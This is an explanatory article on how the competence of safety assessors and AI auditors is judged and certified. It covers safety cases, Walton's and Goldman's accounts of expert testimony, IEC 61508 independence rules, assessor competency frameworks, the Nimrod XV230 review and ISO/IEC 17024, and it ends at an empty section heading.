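# Competence and Credentials of Safety Assessors and AI Auditors

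## What does it mean to say that a safety assessor is competent?

A safety assessor judges whether a system is safe enough for its intended use, usually for people who cannot judge it themselves. Railways, defence projects and nuclear plants have relied on safety assessors for decades. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now look to people in similar roles, such as AI auditors and AI evaluators. Competence is the ability to apply knowledge and skill to do a stated task correctly in a stated field. A credential is any formal sign of competence that a third party issues, such as a certificate, licence, registration or degree. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because a person can have either one without the other.

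An assessor's verdict often becomes part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). That paper is about how to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

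Suppose a safety case for an AI model includes the step "The independent assessor judged the evidence sufficient." A reader who can work through the evidence has little need for this step, but most readers cannot. A minister or a hospital buyer lacks the training, and even a trained reader may not have access to the developer's confidential test results. These readers have to rely on the assessor's judgment instead of the evidence, so they can check only the assessor.

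Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend that engineers keep the direct claims about a system separate from a "confidence argument", which gives reasons to rely on those claims. The step about the assessor belongs in the confidence argument because it adds no fact about the model. Such steps are hard to avoid, since even technical evidence can depend on somebody's authority. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, catalogued ten common patterns of safety argument and the questions a reviewer should ask about each. One pattern relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that software conforms to its specification. The reviewer should ask whether the analysts carried out the proof properly, and Yuan and Kelly note that the answer may be an appeal to the analysts' experience. They write the same about testing.

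Reading the documents carefully does not always help either. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives the example of two failure tables, which list the ways a system can fail and the consequences. The two tables can look identical even if engineers reasoned through one and merely accepted an AI system's draft of the other.

### Walton's scheme for expert opinion

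The philosopher Douglas Walton studied how arguments of this kind work and where they go wrong. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, restates the scheme from his 1997 book *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, in the form that he, Reed and Macagno gave it in 2008. It has two premises. The major premise is that a source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains a proposition A. The minor premise is that E asserts A. The conclusion is that A is true. In the safety case, E is the assessor and A is the claim that the evidence is sufficient. Six critical questions go with the scheme:

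| Critical question | What it asks | Put to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | How well does this assessor judge safety evidence? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Does the expertise cover this kind of system and hazard? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did the assessor write "sufficient", or "sufficient if the tests are repeated"? |
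| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Is the assessor honest and careful? |
| Consistency | Does A fit with what other experts assert? | Would other assessors agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | What did the assessor actually examine? |

Walton treats the argument as defeasible, meaning that it holds for now but can fail when new information arrives. If someone asks one of the questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument defaults, and a listener who accepts the premises no longer has to accept the conclusion. Each good answer strengthens the argument.

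Some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others need evidence behind them. Walton's example is an astronomer, Bob, who denies that Pluto is a planet. Bob's expertise in astronomy and the fact that Pluto's status is an astronomical matter are premises of the argument, so whoever relies on Bob has to supply them. The suggestion that Bob is untrustworthy is a counter-argument. In a safety case, then, the developer should tell its readers about the assessor's expertise and field before anybody asks.

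Mizrahi, another philosopher, thinks this whole form of argument is weak. He cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance, and concludes that "an expert says so" gives little or no support to a claim. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the barest version of the argument, and that an expert's word creates a presumption, which critical questions then test. This reply saves the form of the argument but leaves the problem the studies raise, because in a field where experts barely beat chance, no answer to the expertise question can be a good one. Evidence is needed to establish whether credentials identify the people who do better.

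### A real expert outside the field

Walton also warns of a halo effect. Lay people feel presumptuous when they question an expert, so the field question in particular tends to go unasked. For example, in 1999 Sally Clark was tried in England for murdering her two infant sons, and Professor Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, gave evidence for the prosecution. He squared an estimate of the chance of sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers, 1 in 8,543, to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths.

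The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) explained why the figure was invalid. Squaring the probability of one death works only if the two deaths are independent, and unknown genetic or environmental factors may well make a second death in the same family much more likely. Even a correct figure would not have settled the matter, because two murders in one family are also very rare, and the jury needed to know how likely each explanation was relative to the other. The Society asked the Lord Chancellor to ensure that only qualified statisticians presented statistical evidence.

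The jury convicted Clark. Her first appeal failed, but a second quashed the convictions. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his removal from the register, but he won in the High Court. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006), the Court of Appeal then held that expert witnesses have no immunity from disciplinary proceedings, but decided by a majority that Meadow's conduct had not amounted to serious professional misconduct. The judges accepted that he had given his evidence honestly.

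Meadow would therefore have passed on expertise and honesty. But his claim was statistical, though it sounded like paediatrics because it was about the deaths of babies. Safety evidence can be mistaken in the same way. Yuan and Kelly give the example of an insulin pump that never exceeds its maximum dose in 400 tests. A specialist in insulin pumps may find that reassuring, but if the tests are independent and representative of real use, they show with 95% confidence only that the pump fails less often than about once in 134 uses. An assessor needs to know about both pumps and statistics to judge whether this is enough.

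### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Walton's questions tell a reader what to ask, and leave open how someone without expertise could recognise a good answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up that problem for a novice who faces two disagreeing experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
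- agreement from additional experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge the experts' expertise
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Credentials are a form of appraisal by meta-experts. In Goldman's account, established authorities certify a trainee once they are satisfied that the trainee has mastered the methods and knows the propositions they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore a sign that its holder agrees with the certifiers, and it is about as reliable as their own expertise.

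When several assessors with the same training agree, their agreement may add little to one assessor's opinion. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true. In a hypothetical example, an assessor approves 80% of the safe systems she sees and 20% of the unsafe ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A colleague who learned from the same checklist agrees with 90% of her approvals, whether or not the system is safe. Their joint approval multiplies the odds by (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9), which is still 4. If the colleague had the same error rates as her but judged independently, their joint approval would multiply the odds by 16.

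Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. Novices can use them because lay people can later check some answers that only an expert could give at the time. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things demonstrates expertise to people who have none. If that expert then trains or vouches for others, they can gain some of the same credibility. On this account, a credential gets its value from the track record of someone who, directly or through others, trained or vouched for the person holding it.

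Safety assessors can't easily build such records, because a mistaken approval becomes visible only if the system fails. A system can run for years without failing even if the assessor missed something serious. Yuan and Kelly note a pervasive lack of data on how often and how badly computer systems fail. Buyers and regulators therefore have little evidence from outcomes, and rely on credentials instead.

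They also look at interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assessor whose fee comes from the developer has a similar conflict of interest, which is one reason safety standards require independence. Independence helps establish that an assessor is trustworthy, but not that they are an expert or that their expertise is in the relevant field.

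Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's list when it matters. A novice would already need expertise in the field to tell whether experts agree independently or whether a past success is relevant. In long-running disputes, both sides can point to excellent credentials, and people accept credentials from institutions they already trust. Levy compares the novice who adjudicates between experts to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in somebody else's field.

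Levy is discussing public controversies, such as the one over climate change, where one side may be trying to mislead. The reader of a safety case, by contrast, often has only one assessor to consider and no rival. His objection still applies in one respect, because a certificate helps readers only if they have grounds to trust its issuer. Institutions have responded by having someone check the issuers too.

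### Competence and the ways to vouch for it

Competence requires a safety assessor to apply her knowledge, skill and experience to the case in hand, though everyday talk runs these things together. For example, she may know what a failure table is for, be able to draw one up, and have reviewed them for the railways for ten years, but she must also notice when the table she is assessing omits a hazard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". ERA's *Competence*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces this definition. HSE's *What is competence?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise includes training, skills, experience and knowledge, along with the ability to apply them.

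In *Why is competence important?*, the regulator HSE asks for performance to a recognised standard "on a regular basis", so one good result is not enough. The guidance also cites poor management of competence as a contributor to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia and BP's Texas City refinery.

Nobody can observe competence directly, so institutions vouch for it. Much of their vocabulary comes from ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard also numbered ISO/IEC 17000. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Four terms from this world and from professional regulation are easy to confuse:

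| Term | Who vouches | For whom | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of persons | A certification body | An individual | An assessment against the requirements of a published scheme |
| Accreditation | An authoritative accreditation body | A certification body, laboratory or inspection body | An assessment of its competence to do its work |
| Licence | The state | An individual or firm that wants legal permission to practise | A check of qualifications |
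| Registration | The keeper of an official list | Whoever is on the list | Sometimes a check of competence, sometimes only an application |

Certification bodies also certify organisations, products and processes. An AI company might hold a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and processes for governing its AI, without any of its staff being certified. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the certification body, but never meets most of the people that body certifies. A certificate attests only that somebody has demonstrated that certain requirements are met, which is less than many buyers suppose. ISO's definition, as given in Gaia-X's *Attestation* entry, adds that this assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. If the published requirements leave out a skill that a buyer cares about, the certificate doesn't show whether the holder has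 it.

### Kinds of assessor

The skills an assessor needs depend on the question they have to answer. For example, a company might want to sell an AI system for reading chest X-rays to hospitals in the European Union.

An independent safety assessor (ISA) is a person or team outside the project who judges whether the system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. Four British professional bodies support the ISA Working Group, whose 2011 guidance, *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?*, says an assessor should be "demonstrably competent" and warns that one who helps write the safety case may no longer be independent. There was then no central list of ISAs and no single route to becoming one, but the group had published a competence framework to help customers choose.

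A certification auditor works for a certification body and checks whether an organisation meets a standard. For the X-ray company this could be ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies what an AI management system must contain. The auditor looks at policies, records and responsibilities. A good result is some evidence about how the company works but much weaker evidence about the X-ray system because, as Yuan and Kelly point out, nobody can demonstrate a direct causal link between following prescribed processes and a high level of safety.

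A reviewer at a notified body must determine whether a product meets its legal requirements. Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to assess certain products before companies may sell them.

"AI auditor" is the loosest of these titles. It covers any third party who checks an AI developer, system or model against stated criteria and reports the findings. The criteria might concern bias, security, or whether a company has followed its own safety policy, so the title alone doesn't identify the field in which an auditor is competent.

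An AI evaluator runs experiments on a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The results may become evidence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the "inability" argument, in which a developer argues that its model is not capable of causing a given harm. An evaluator can report that the model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. An independent safety assessor then has to decide whether the task was hard enough, whether a determined user could have got more out of the model, and how much doubt is tolerable. A person can be very good at building tests without being good at making these judgments.

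## How do safety-critical industries decide who may judge a safety case?

Many industries that build hazardous equipment choose their assessors under IEC 61508, or under a standard that adapts it to their sector. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly, as in a gas platform's emergency shutdown system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998 and replaced that version with a second edition, *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

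This standard requires someone to carry out a functional safety assessment, a judgment on whether the system has achieved the safety it needs. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) equates this role with that of the independent safety assessor (ISA). The assessor must be both competent and independent, but the standard is much more exact about independence.

### What IEC 61508 requires

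Under the functional safety standard IEC 61508, everyone involved should have "appropriate training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications relevant to the specific duties" they perform. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes this clause in *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007). The clause was only a recommendation in the standard's 1998 edition but became a condition of compliance in the second. Because competence has to match specific duties, an employer can't comply by showing that an assessor is a good engineer in general. However, the standard gives no method for defining or assessing competence, as the Australian safety engineer Generowicz points out in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* (2013).

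The rules on independence depend on the safety integrity level (SIL), which is a target for how reliably a safety function must work. The IEC defines four levels by how often the function may fail:

| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Independent person or department |
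| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Independent organisation |

These chances apply to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. For functions that act often or continuously, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures to one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

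*Functional Safety Assessments*, from the control systems company Yokogawa, reproduces the table of independence levels. A colleague who had no part in the work may assess it at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. SIL 2 and SIL 3 each allow a choice between two degrees of independence, and the stricter one is more appropriate when the developers have not built anything similar before or when the design is unusually complex or new.

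A large firm may use an in-house body as the separate organisation if that body's management and resources are separate from the developers', according to *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron. A small firm may have to look outside the company even for an independent person.

Assessors matter more at the higher levels because developers can show less by testing. By the same calculation as for the insulin pump, a developer would need about 30,000 failure-free tests to show that a function fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Few projects can run that many, so the verdict depends largely on the assessor's judgment of the design and the analysis.

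Froome helped write the British defence standard that introduced the ISA role in 1991. He thinks independence is meant to let an assessor give an expert opinion without commercial or other pressure, and that a searching assessment should help her career rather than damage it. But independence can also rule out people who work for competitors. A contractor may reasonably refuse such an assessor, since she can't forget the confidential information she has seen. Froome accepts that excluding competitors' staff may make it difficult to find an assessor with experience in the field, because they include many of the people who know the technology.

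### How employers are supposed to judge competence

The Health and Safety Executive wrote its 2007 guidance with two professional bodies, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the British Computer Society (BCS), to fill the gap the standard leaves. Employers don't have to follow the guidance, but those who do will normally satisfy British law. It applies to everyone whose work affects a safety-related system, including managers and assessors.

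An employer first lists the activities that safety depends on and asks what could happen if somebody did each one badly. It groups related activities into roles, such as designing software for emergency shutdown systems. It then sets competence criteria for each role, covering technical skills, behaviour and knowledge, and tests the criteria, perhaps in a pilot study, before relying on them.

The guidance contains no criteria of its own, so employers write or borrow them. The IET, the BCS and the regulator had already published a set in 1999. Generowicz describes its twelve units, which range from hazard analysis to independent safety assessment, and its three levels: supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert. For the task of defining a project's scope, a supervised practitioner only has to identify the information needed and describe how to get it. Practitioners and experts must illustrate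 how real projects collected it, using design documents, minutes or similar records.

The publishers made only minor changes to these criteria in 2007. In 2016 the IET issued a Code of Practice on competence for safety-related systems practitioners. The separate framework for ISAs predates that code and still refers readers to the older criteria. The IET's web page for the framework, *Competency framework for independent safety assessors (ISAs)* (2013), dates the last reissue to 2013.

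Once the criteria exist, an assessor compares each person's evidence with them. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a fictional engineer, John Smith, who is being assessed for a role designing software for SIL 2 or 3 shutdown systems at chemical and petrochemical plants. Smith presents a sound design he made for a car plant, where a programmable controller runs a sequence of operations, and he can explain how the design follows his company's procedures. The assessor notes that he is an experienced software designer but has "no specific expertise in shutdown system design". Both jobs use the same kind of controller, but a shutdown system has to act when other equipment has already failed, and Smith's evidence doesn't show that he understands those failures.

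If the shortfall is minor, the employer may let the person do a similar job under closer supervision. According to the guidance, some skills also transfer between jobs more easily than others. Someone who can connect wires according to a diagram can probably do it anywhere, and a certificate can record that. But a person who writes good software for car engines may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails, and isn't fully competent to write software for one until they do.

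A certificate can reduce the work of an employer's own assessment but does not replace it. The employer should ask whether the certifier tested experience or only theory, and whether the test came straight after a course, because such a test may show only short-term memory. The employer should also check how closely the sector and technology in which the person was assessed match those of the job.

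The assessor records what the person is competent to do, in what context, with what restrictions and until when. Managers should assign people only work that the record covers and give them the authority to refuse anything else. Managers should also monitor people's work, because competent people can become less competent without noticing, as technology changes or routine leads to bad habits. Evidence of this can come from incidents, repeated mistakes or a colleague's concerns. When somebody performs badly, the employer should consider causes such as stress and commercial pressure as well as the person's ability. The person should be reassessed before the record expires, and the employer should check whether the record is still valid whenever the person's responsibilities change.

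People who assess others must go through the same process, with their own criteria and regular assessments. Somebody must in turn be competent to assess them, and in this scheme the final responsibility lies with the employer's senior managers.

### Choosing an independent safety assessor

A buyer who hires an independent safety assessor (ISA) from outside has less evidence of the assessor's competence than an employer who sees its staff every day. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) sets out the technical skills, behaviour and knowledge that such buyers can look for. Technical skills include hazard analysis, auditing and the assessment of safety cases. Behaviour includes integrity, interviewing skills and the ability to resist inappropriate influence. Knowledge covers the field and its technology, the relevant law and standards, and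 neighbouring disciplines such as human factors.

The framework uses the same three levels as the older criteria. A supervised practitioner works under someone more experienced, and a practitioner works alone. An expert understands why engineers do things a certain way, knows how systems have failed and can handle novel situations. Evidence may come from past projects, formally assessed courses, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers or work on standards committees. The group calls training a useful indicator that is "not sufficient on its own".

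Suppose a railway is replacing the interlocking at a junction. An interlocking is the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. The new one runs on software and must meet SIL 4. A chartered engineer applies to lead the assessment. She has spent twelve years assessing train brake software and holds a functional safety certificate.

The railway first describes the system as complex, critical and dependent on software for most of its safety. The railway then uses the framework's categories to work out what the assessor must know and be able to do.

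- **Assessment skills.** She supplies reports that she wrote on safety cases for brakes. They show that she can follow an argument and find the gaps in it, so the railway rates her an expert.
- **Law and standards.** Brakes and signalling fall under the same British railway safety regulations and the same general railway standard, EN 50126. Most of her knowledge carries over.
- **Software.** Her experience is relevant, but the railway asks whether she has dealt with the methods used in this interlocking, such as formal verification.
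- **Knowledge of the field.** The framework gives signalling and rolling stock as separate examples of domain knowledge. She knows how brakes fail. She has never had to look for errors in the data that tell an interlocking how the tracks are laid out, so here she is at most a supervised practitioner.

On this evidence, the railway shouldn't let her assess the interlocking alone. It could ask her firm to add a signalling specialist, since the framework requires team members to have the necessary competence between them. It might also prefer the specialist to lead, because lead assessors usually need a set number of years in the field. Either way, the assessors should justify their competence in writing before they start. The railway should ask Walton's field question separately for each part of the job.

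The method depends on the buyer's knowledge, though. Somebody at the railway has to know that signalling and brakes fail in different ways. The ISA Working Group says buyers must be competent to judge the evidence, and should hire a safety adviser if they are not. The buyer then has to choose the adviser, and so faces the difficulty Levy raised about novices choosing between experts.

The framework supports the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), which sets out ten requirements. An ISA must be competent and independent, and must separate fact from opinion in formal reports. If others reject her judgment on safety, she must try to make the implications known to those responsible, but she has no veto. Froome notes that in defence projects the project team could overrule the assessor because it kept full responsibility for safety.

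Neither the code nor the framework explicitly requires assessors to decline work outside their competence. The code tells them to get specialist support when they lack expertise, and the framework warns them to know their limits and not to overstate their competence. The 2007 guidance goes further by telling employers to let staff refuse such work. Freelance assessors have no employer to back them and lose the fee if they refuse.

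The code is also voluntary. The working group wanted people to use both documents pragmatically and discouraged treating them as checklists for formal compliance (Kinnersly and Spalding, 2010, *Code of Practice and Competencies for ISAs*). That leaves room for judgment, but an ISA who claims to follow the code may not have passed any check.

### Certificates compared with portfolios

In 2005 Froome knew of only one British scheme in which an outside body assessed independent safety assessors (ISAs), and it had very few registrants. Projects usually had to rely on evidence from the assessors or their employers. Certificates for functional safety engineers in general were more successful, and Generowicz compared the main ones as they stood in 2013.

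TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, offered a Functional Safety Engineer certificate. Candidates needed an engineering degree or equivalent and at least three years' experience in functional safety. They typically took a three-day course and sat the examination on the fourth day. To become a Functional Safety Expert, they needed ten years' experience and had to write their own complete course and examination. The company exida ran the Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) programme, which relied on a more standardised examination with a pass mark of at least 80%. It also required experience, but accepted degrees and professional licences in place of some of it.

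Generowicz asks which of these certificates best measures competence and answers "none of them". An examination can show that candidates understand the standards and can calculate how likely a safety function is to fail, but in practice it can't show whether they write complete safety requirements, inspect software well, lead a team or judge the competence of others. The International Society of Automation, an American engineering body, accepted this about its own certificates and said they recognised education only. It distinguished them from certification programmes, such as those ISO/IEC 17024 covers, in which candidates must demonstrate the skills that a particular job requires.

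The CFSE's promoters claimed more, describing their certificate as "the proof of competence demanded by safety standards" and pointing out that they had derived its content from the activities in IEC 61508 and related standards. They also cited the programme's consistency, which is an advantage because candidates who sit a common examination are easier to compare than candidates who each bring different evidence to a different assessor. But deriving the content from the standards shows only that the questions cover the right subjects, not that people who answer them correctly do the work well.

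Generowicz isn't neutral either, since he holds the TÜV Rheinland expert certificate and his firm has used the IET criteria since 2004. He writes that the criteria work well in practice, but gives no figures on how people who met them performed. His case against examinations still holds without such figures, because it is based on what an examination leaves out. The regulator's doubt about short-term memory also applies to the TÜV Rheinland examination, which is held the day after the course.

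The UK Ministry of Defence uses a portfolio and an interview instead. Its procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support, issues "safety delegations", letters that authorise staff to make important safety recommendations and sign certain safety documents. The holders work inside the projects, so they are not ISAs, but the organisation also needs to know that they are competent. *Acquisition Safety Assessment of Safety Delegated (SD) Assignment Holders* (Henstridge, 2024) sets out the procedure.

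The candidate submits a CV and a record of evidence in five areas:

- behaviour, such as communication and leadership
- core engineering skills
- the management of system safety
- systems thinking, meaning an understanding of how equipment, people and surroundings combine to create risks
- the particular environment, such as that of fixed-wing aircraft

The assessor reads this beforehand, prepares questions about the gaps and interviews the candidate for 30 to 45 minutes. In a companion guide, Henstridge (2024) tells assessors to look for real examples rather than theory, and to bring in a second assessor where the post needs specialist skills.

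The result is "Competent", "Competent with Caveat(s)" or "Not Yet Competent". A caveat might require a competent colleague to review the person's main outputs, or set a deadline for missing training. A full pass lasts for at most five years, and ends earlier if the person changes assignment, because a new post requires a new assessment. The interview is short for the five areas it covers. It may also have only one assessor, who can be the candidate's own superior and may need the post filled.

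Nunns's *Functional Safety Assessments & IEC 61508* describes how ABB, an engineering company that supplies safety systems from centres in 25 countries, approves in-house assessors. The assessors must be independent of the projects they judge. Candidates need at least two years on safety projects and several internal courses. The TÜV engineer certificate is desirable but not compulsory. Candidates list their past projects, with the safety integrity levels (SILs) involved and their own responsibilities, and give evidence against core competencies such as system architecture, software, and verification and validation. Two managers review the file and interview the candidate if necessary.

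Successful candidates become provisional assessors and take a three-day course. They spend about two thirds of it working in groups on documents from a real project, which ABB has edited to remove confidential details and introduce errors and omissions. Experienced assessors then observe them on an agreed number of real assessments before ABB gives them full status.

A CV shows that somebody has worked as an assessor, but not how many faults they missed. In the ABB exercise the trainers plant the errors themselves, so they can see which ones the candidates miss. This is close to a proficiency test, in which assessors judge cases whose right answers the organiser knows. However, the candidates work in groups, so a weak candidate can benefit from a strong one, and Nunns doesn't report how many errors they find or whether those who find more go on to make better assessments.

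### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Bad assessments can have causes other than a lack of expertise. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and a hot air duct had ignited it. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

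RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that proper skill, care and attention would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In his executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames all three organisations.

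BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At the 2004 handover meetings, it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The Ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". It had also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case.

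QinetiQ never clarified its role. The Independent reported Haddon-Cave's view that it should have been the Ministry's "conscience". It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave described its approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

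Some of this was a matter of competence. He wrote of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" in the production of the safety case, and an adviser who understood the aircraft better might have asked sharper questions. But the adviser approved reports without reading them, and avoiding that mistake takes no special knowledge of aircraft. Although BAE Systems had been misleading, an engineer who opened the reports would have had a good chance of noticing that so many hazards were unresolved. QinetiQ's failure was therefore mostly one of conduct, made worse because nobody had defined its role. Checking for a certificate in functional safety would not have revealed the problem, but asking Walton's question about backup evidence would have, because an honest answer would have shown that the adviser had examined none of the reports.

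The people involved also expected to find little. They widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for the same tendency. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists, among other faults, audits that tend to examine how a safety case was produced rather than the safety case itself. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the outsourced work had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not".

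After the Review, QinetiQ commissioned Sir Robert Nelson to examine the criticisms and, as GovConWire (2010) reported, created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation. The government set up the Military Aviation Authority, which the MAA External Audit Panel describes as the sole regulator of air safety across defence. Haddon-Cave had also recommended that the Ministry bring safety cases back in-house.

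The ISA Working Group issued the first version of its ISA code in December 2008, before Haddon-Cave's Review came out. The group later checked the code against the Review and published a third version in March 2012. The change history doesn't identify which clauses changed as a result, but several in the 2012 version address what went wrong with the Nimrod. Under these clauses, everyone concerned should know the ISA's role and responsibilities. The ISA should examine direct evidence about the system as well as evidence about the process, and should speak up if she lacks the time or resources to do the work properly.

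The ISA Working Group also includes integrity and independence of mind in its competency framework, but notes that buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they hire an assessor. A buyer who checks only training, qualifications and past projects may not find out whether the assessor will read the reports. The year before the crash, Froome had suggested a more direct check, in which the project goes through the safety argument to see which parts the assessor has covered.

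## How does certification of persons work, and what does a pass show?

A railway that replaces an interlocking once every ten years is unlikely to build its own examination for assessors. A certification body can, because many candidates share the cost and many employers can use the results. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, sets rules for designing and running a certification scheme but has no syllabus for any occupation.

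ISO (2026) published the third edition in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition, and certification bodies have three years to switch. Of two American accreditation bodies, IAS (2026) stopped taking applications under the old edition on 1 September 2026, while PJLA (2026) will take them until the end of 2027. Accreditation under the old edition ends in late March 2029, so in late 2026 an accredited body may be working to either edition.

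ISO's foreword lists three main changes: revised definitions, wording shared with related standards, and new rules for bodies that use AI in certification. Under the final draft that ISO put to a vote in November 2025, a body that uses AI to mark answers, for example, must have subject experts validate the results and must keep the AI under human oversight. It must also show that this use is valid, reliable and fair. The new rules don't cover how to examine people who assess AI.

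### From the job to the certificate

A body that wants to certify people who assess railway interlockings begins with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what they need to do it well. The body might interview assessors, watch them work, and survey a larger group about how often they do each task and how much harm a mistake could cause. The draft new edition that ISO (2025) circulated in February requires the analysis to identify the tasks and the competence each one needs. One task might be to check an interlocking's track layout data, which requires an assessor to understand signalling and be able to spot where the data and the track plan disagree.

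The analysis also has to settle which tasks a certificate holder must do personally. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes an American case in which a court ruled that a chiropractic college had to provide a visually impaired student with a sighted assistant to read X-rays. The ruling suggests that a chiropractor can delegate this task. An interlocking assessor might likewise leave the statistics to a colleague. The certification body would then have to make sure that nobody takes her certificate as evidence that she can do statistics.

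The body writes its findings into a scheme, the set of rules for one kind of certificate. According to the 2025 draft, the scheme must describe the job and the competence it requires, the methods of assessment, and the grounds for withdrawing a certificate. Subject experts must help develop the scheme. Employers, certified people and others with a significant interest must have fair representation, and none may dominate. The scheme also defines the certificate's scope, which buyers should read first because it sets out the jobs or functions that a holder can perform competently.

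Most schemes have prerequisites, such as a degree or several years' experience. They may also require training, but a body that sells both courses and certificates has a financial reason to pass its own students. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), the European adoption of the new edition, classes this arrangement as a threat to impartiality. The body must not suggest that taking its own course makes certification easier, or require that course when an equivalent one exists.

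Candidates then take an examination. Experts usually write the questions to a plan that gives each task a share of the marks, and try them out before they count towards anyone's result. Different versions must be comparable in content and difficulty, so that a candidate's result doesn't depend on when they sit the examination. The certification body must keep checking how well each examination performs, for instance by collecting statistics, and correct any faults. It must also verify candidates' identities, supervise them, look for signs of cheating and consider the risks of reusing questions.

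A candidate who passes the examination doesn't automatically receive a certificate. Under the 2025 draft, somebody who neither examined nor trained the candidate must decide whether the evidence meets every requirement of the scheme. A trainer may want a student to succeed, and an examiner may have come to like or dislike the candidate. The certification body can hire outsiders to run the examination, but it must make this decision itself.

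After certification, the body may monitor the holder's performance, which the standard calls surveillance, but a scheme doesn't have to include this. Recertification checks at set intervals that the holder is still competent. The body must justify the interval, taking account of how quickly the technology is changing, how mature the field is and what harm an incompetent person could do. It must consider several kinds of evidence, including work records, structured interviews, on-site assessment and another examination. The holder's own statement that she has kept up to date is not enough.

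Certificate holders must promptly tell the certification body about anything that could affect their ability to meet the requirements. The body can suspend a certificate, and must withdraw it or narrow its scope if the holder doesn't resolve the problem in time. Buyers can ask the body whether a certificate is still valid. But if the scheme has no surveillance and nobody complains, the body may learn nothing about a holder's mistakes before recertification.

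### Setting the pass mark

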